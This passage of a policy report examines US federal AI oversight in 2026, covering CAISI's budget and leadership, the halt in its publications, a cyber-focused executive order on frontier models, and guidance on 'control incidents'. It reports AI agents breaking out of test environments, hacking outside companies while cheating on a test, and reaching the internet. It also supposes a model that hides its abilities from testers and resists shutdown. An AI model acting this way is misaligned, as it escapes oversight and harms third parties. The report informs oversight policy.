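The accuracy figures give some indication of how reliable a model would be for a novice who needs five correct answers in a row, each about as hard as a typical DualChem question, and can't recognize a wrong one. If errors are independent, a model that is right 67% of the time gets all five right about 14% of the time (0.67⁵), and one that is right half the time does so about 3% of the time. A trained chemist would spot and correct many of the errors, so a model at this level may help people with some expertise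 more than it helps beginners. These estimates don't account for the difficulty of obtaining the materials or handling them safely.

### Budget and leadership

CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, according to AP, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has to cover model testing, guidance, standards and the study of foreign AI.

Officials and legislators from both parties have said this is too little. At a House hearing in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thought it needed close to $100 million a year (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A bill he drafted with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorize that amount, but a dispute over its provision overriding state laws all but ended its chances in that Congress. In June,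 legislators tried to add money for CAISI to another bill, but a procedural rule stopped them (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

Leadership was unstable too. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as director four days after starting. The White House asked him to resign, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter first says that Fall resigned and later that the White House ousted him. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* calls his departure a resignation.

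Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting director of the center, which still had no permanent head in November. An acting director who also runs a much larger agency is less likely to begin work in a new area, and autonomy would have been fairly new for CAISI. But weak leadership and a small budget affect every domain, so they aren't enough to show that officials cared less about loss of control than about chemical weapons.

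### The new name and the White House

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a presidential order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, in federal usage. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The federal term means AI, so the new name doesn't suggest that the center has turned to the risks of such systems. Anyone who tracks federal policy by searching documents for "artificial intelligence" could miss those that use the new term.

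AP, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that the center's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office as well as the Commerce Department. Critics feared that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center saw a wider pattern of the administration treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He pointed out that the president had put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, with the Pentagon's technology chief also taking part. The narrowing Toh describes is different from the one concerning loss of control. National security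 officials have their own reasons to worry about AI systems that nobody can control, but they are less likely to discuss those worries in public.

### The halt in publication

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order on frontier models. CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House also had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's role.

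Questions from Congress began before August, the date AP gives. On 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He praised CAISI's work on Chinese models and argued that public findings help other researchers. He also wanted the NSA to have a role and to work with CAISI.

The halt wasn't complete, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have exempted foreign systems or cleared these two reports individually. By November, AP was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. The DualChem results had come out by then, but through Scale. NIST could still issue guidance, as it did on control incidents in October.

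In his letter of 13 August, Khanna made the narrower complaint that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the action plan had called for them. He blamed unstable leadership and policy at CAISI. The June halt can't fully explain the change, since the DeepSeek V4 report of 1 May had already left the subject out. The plan called for publication only "as appropriate", so officials could keep such findings private.

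The halt makes the record after July 2026 much less informative to outsiders trying to judge priorities. If CAISI publishes nothing about autonomy, it may have run no tests, run them and found nothing alarming, or found something that officials decided to keep secret. The same uncertainty applies to hacking, where security agencies have the strongest reasons to withhold results, so a shortage of public findings could mean that the government takes it more seriously.

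Autonomy tests would matter most for new American models before release, but CAISI wasn't publishing those results even before June. Developers can describe government tests in their own reports, as OpenAI did when it mentioned the institutes' tests of o1, but they decide what to include. The published evaluations are therefore good evidence of how CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, but much weaker evidence of what it looked for in the American models it tested privately.

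## The June 2026 order on frontier models and the October 2026 guidance on control incidents

White House officials halted CAISI's publications while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order created a process for the government to examine American models before release, selecting them only by their hacking ability. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on AI agents that exceed their operators' limits without being told to. The guidance suggests that federal attention is broadening, although the order seemed to narrow it further.

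### What makes a model "covered"

Under section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a covered frontier model is one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold set by the government. The order doesn't give the threshold. It told the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days, by 1 August, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Together they should work roughly like this:

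1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmarks.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
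5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

A developer can decline all of this. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

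The NSA had a supporting role under the 2024 memorandum, but under the June order its director makes the central decision. Officials only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and the text doesn't mention CAISI.

Earlier drafts were stricter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an unsigned early version would have made the review mandatory. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and worried about competition with China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* says that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised objections with him in person.

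The shorter 30-day period is probably enough for hacking tests. CAISI took until 22 days after GLM-5.2's release to finish evaluating it, and needed only about a week for a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. Thirty days is much less useful for an uplift trial with novices in a laboratory, or for watching how an agent behaves over weeks of work.

### One domain where there had been three

The table compares the definition with the one in Executive Order 14110.

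| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities that count | CBRN weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control, as examples | Cyber capability only |
| Who sets the line | The order itself, with compute thresholds that Commerce could update | The NSA's director, after consultation |
| Whether outsiders can see the test | Yes | No, the benchmarks are classified |
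| What the developer has to do | Report to the government | Nothing |

Suppose one large general-purpose model is excellent at breaking into networks. A second is mediocre at hacking but gives novices reliable help with dangerous pathogens. A third is also mediocre at hacking, but it hides its abilities from testers and interferes with attempts to shut it down. All three could have met the 2023 definition, but only the first would be a covered frontier model under the June order.

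Such clear-cut cases may be rare, because a model that is among the best at hacking tends to be strong at most other things. A cyber threshold might therefore cover nearly all the leading general-purpose models. The order also doesn't restrict what agencies may test for once they have access, so they could look for biological risks or unwanted autonomy. Specialized biology models are the clearest omission, because they could be dangerous without being able to hack anything. The 2023 order gave them their own, much lower compute threshold.

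The section on criminal enforcement is similarly limited. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. If an agent breaks in without being instructed to, it is much less clear whom a prosecutor would charge.

### Why cyber came first

The evidence on AI models' hacking abilities had changed quickly that spring. Tom's Hardware reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first let only a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies use the model. The company announced access for 150 more organizations on the day Trump signed the order.

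According to Business Standard, the model's abilities led the administration to speed up its work on AI policy. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, ran that effort and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. By early May officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their first plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The final order is close to that position.

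A software maker can check a reported flaw itself, and a patch confirms that the flaw was real. Evidence about biological weapons is much less direct. The order therefore roughly fits the administration's decision a year earlier to focus on "demonstrable risks".

Evidence may not be the only reason officials limited early access to cyber. Whatever they thought of the other domains, they also had a practical reason, because early access is a particularly good remedy for hacking. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before criminals do can use it to find and repair its own weak points. A hospital that hears about a dangerous biology model a month early can't do anything comparable. Giving a model that might escape control to more organizations before release could even add to the risk.

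Work on those domains continued elsewhere. The DualChem chemistry benchmark and the new DNA screening policy both came out in the autumn.

### The framework that companies saw in August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline. Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August and said they had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

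Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google and reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Agreeing in a meeting doesn't commit a company to submit any particular model, so the models the government receives will be better evidence of who has joined.

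The reported definition of a covered model differs from the one in the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, describes a covered model as closed-source, state of the art and posing "national security risks", without clearly defining the last two conditions. National security risks could easily include help with biological weapons, and perhaps a model that escapes its operators. But the order lets the NSA's director designate models only for their cyber capability, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. The broader wording may therefore change little in practice.

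A month later, the companies were still unsure what the definition covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials hadn't let attendees photograph or scan the document, so those involved were working largely from memory. One source described the definition as the government telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

The framework excludes open models. As a result, the public can read CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models but not the government's tests of the American models the framework was built for. DeepSeek and Alibaba were never likely to join a voluntary US scheme, so the exclusion matters more for American companies that release open models. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes a check before release more useful. Nolan reports that some of these companies also feared customers would prefer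 closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

Under one reported provision, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model during the review, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These precautions are probably meant to prevent theft, but they would also make it harder for a model to do damage unnoticed. They would come late, however, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to launch, and by then a company may have been testing and using a model internally for months.

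### The summer's incidents and the guidance of 16 October

In July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Anthropic then confirmed that its models had breached outside organizations three times, and Meta disclosed a similar breach in August. In September OpenAI halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its testing environment and reached the open internet.

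The UK government's AI Security Institute saw the same kind of behavior in July, with unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an op-ed in Eurasia Review, notes that the institute found no resulting harm. It also warns against treating the figure as a failure rate for ordinary products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards.

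Human error contributed to some of these cases. The contractor that ran Meta's test said the model got internet access through a badly configured environment and did not escape from a sealed one. Even so, nobody had told the model to break into another company.

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on 16 October. It is voluntary and mainly concerns the training and evaluation of advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which a highly capable agent takes significant actions that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither its operator nor an adversary directed it to. This definition excludes cases where an agent follows a hijacker's hidden instructions.

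The October definition described loss of control more directly than any earlier federal text. It doesn't require deception, which was part of the 2023 order's example. It also clearly excludes attacks that a person ordered, unlike the 2024 memorandum's test.

CAISI developed the guidance with NSA and CISA. Members of Task Group 8, which works on agent monitoring and containment in NIST's consortium, gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The consortium had six groups in May, so Task Group 8 appears to have been added later.

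The October 2026 guidance advises developers about control incidents. It doesn't restore the testing mandate that the June 2025 statement left out, or require any agency to check a new model for a tendency to cause such incidents. That tendency also doesn't make a model "covered" under the June 2026 order.

### Whether loss of control had become demonstrable

The timing of the guidance suggests that the risk of agents acting outside their instructions had become "demonstrable", as Commerce had put it. By October 2026, testers had recorded agents doing this, and real companies had suffered break-ins as a result. These incidents fit every reading of "demonstrable risks" except the one that requires human misuse, and the three agencies still issued guidance on them.

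But federal work on the subject had started before July. NIST credited the guidance to the Action Plan's item on incident response, on which it held a workshop in May. The slides *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quote the plan's concern that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that at the end of April the NSA and agencies from four allied countries published security guidance on AI agents that listed "behavior risks" among the dangers. Since 2025, CAISI had been studying agents that cheat on tests.

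The incidents therefore can't have started this work, but they probably changed its direction. A document based on the plan alone would most naturally have dealt with failures in places like power grids and hospitals. The October guidance instead deals mainly with training and evaluation at AI developers, where the summer's incidents began, and with actions that nobody ordered, the unusual feature of those incidents.

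This somewhat supports the 2025 filter, whose defenders could say that officials added a risk once the evidence appeared. But that evidence included intrusions into real companies. If the government had kept running autonomy tests from 2024 onwards, it might have seen the behavior earlier and in a safer setting. That is uncertain, because AISI's 2024 tests hadn't looked for uninstructed behavior and models were much weaker then.

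### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that access systems in unintended ways. The first three are the examples in Commerce's June 2025 statement. The fourth covers part of what the 2024 memorandum called system autonomy, so by late September a risk of this kind was again in a text the president had signed. However, the accord leaves the work to the companies, and Trump called it only "morally binding".

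The Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton has a less specific mandate. Its charter calls for a review of AI risks and of how the government learns about "hacks, breaches, and other incidents", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That wording could cover control incidents as well as ordinary data theft. Clayton emphasized a different danger, falling behind foreign adversaries. The force has 120 days to report, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027 if the count began in early October.

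### The dispute over voluntary, cyber-centered rules

The administration's first argument is about competition. The order's statement of purpose attributes American leadership in AI partly to refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump said at the accord's signing that the country can't slow down because China and others would catch up, and that companies understand they have to police themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and said the laboratories must accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

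Some evidence supports this position. OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model the same month, both before the framework was ready. OpenAI also stopped its training runs in September without a legal order. A voluntary scheme could start within 60 days, while Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier models. Keeping hacking benchmarks secret also makes sense, because a detailed public test could show attackers which abilities to look for.

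The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order depends on existing appropriations. The Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse on software flaws that the order required it to set up.

Others doubted that the scheme was really voluntary. In June the government had placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. A developer that remembers this may submit its next model even if it would rather not. That would reduce the gap in coverage but give officials a lot of unwritten power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role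 in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and ARI argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only companies know what is in it. Semafor reported that companies that weren't at the briefing may not volunteer for a process they know so little about. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to run the oversight.

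On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that both real safety concerns and business interests motivated this call, since large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than smaller rivals can.

Most of these critics wanted the rules to be public, binding or under civilian authority, but said little about which risks the rules should cover. Even if Congress made the June order's review compulsory, a company would have no duty to submit a model that was dangerous only in biology or only because it resisted control, unless Congress also changed the order's definition.

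The most specific complaint about loss of control concerned reporting. Axios found that the August framework had no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that an advanced model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face breach. State laws didn't cover these incidents either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the October guidance can't create a comparable duty because it is voluntary. The op-ed in Eurasia Review proposes a common format for reporting near misses, so that a laboratory in one country could learn from an agent that got around its limits in another.
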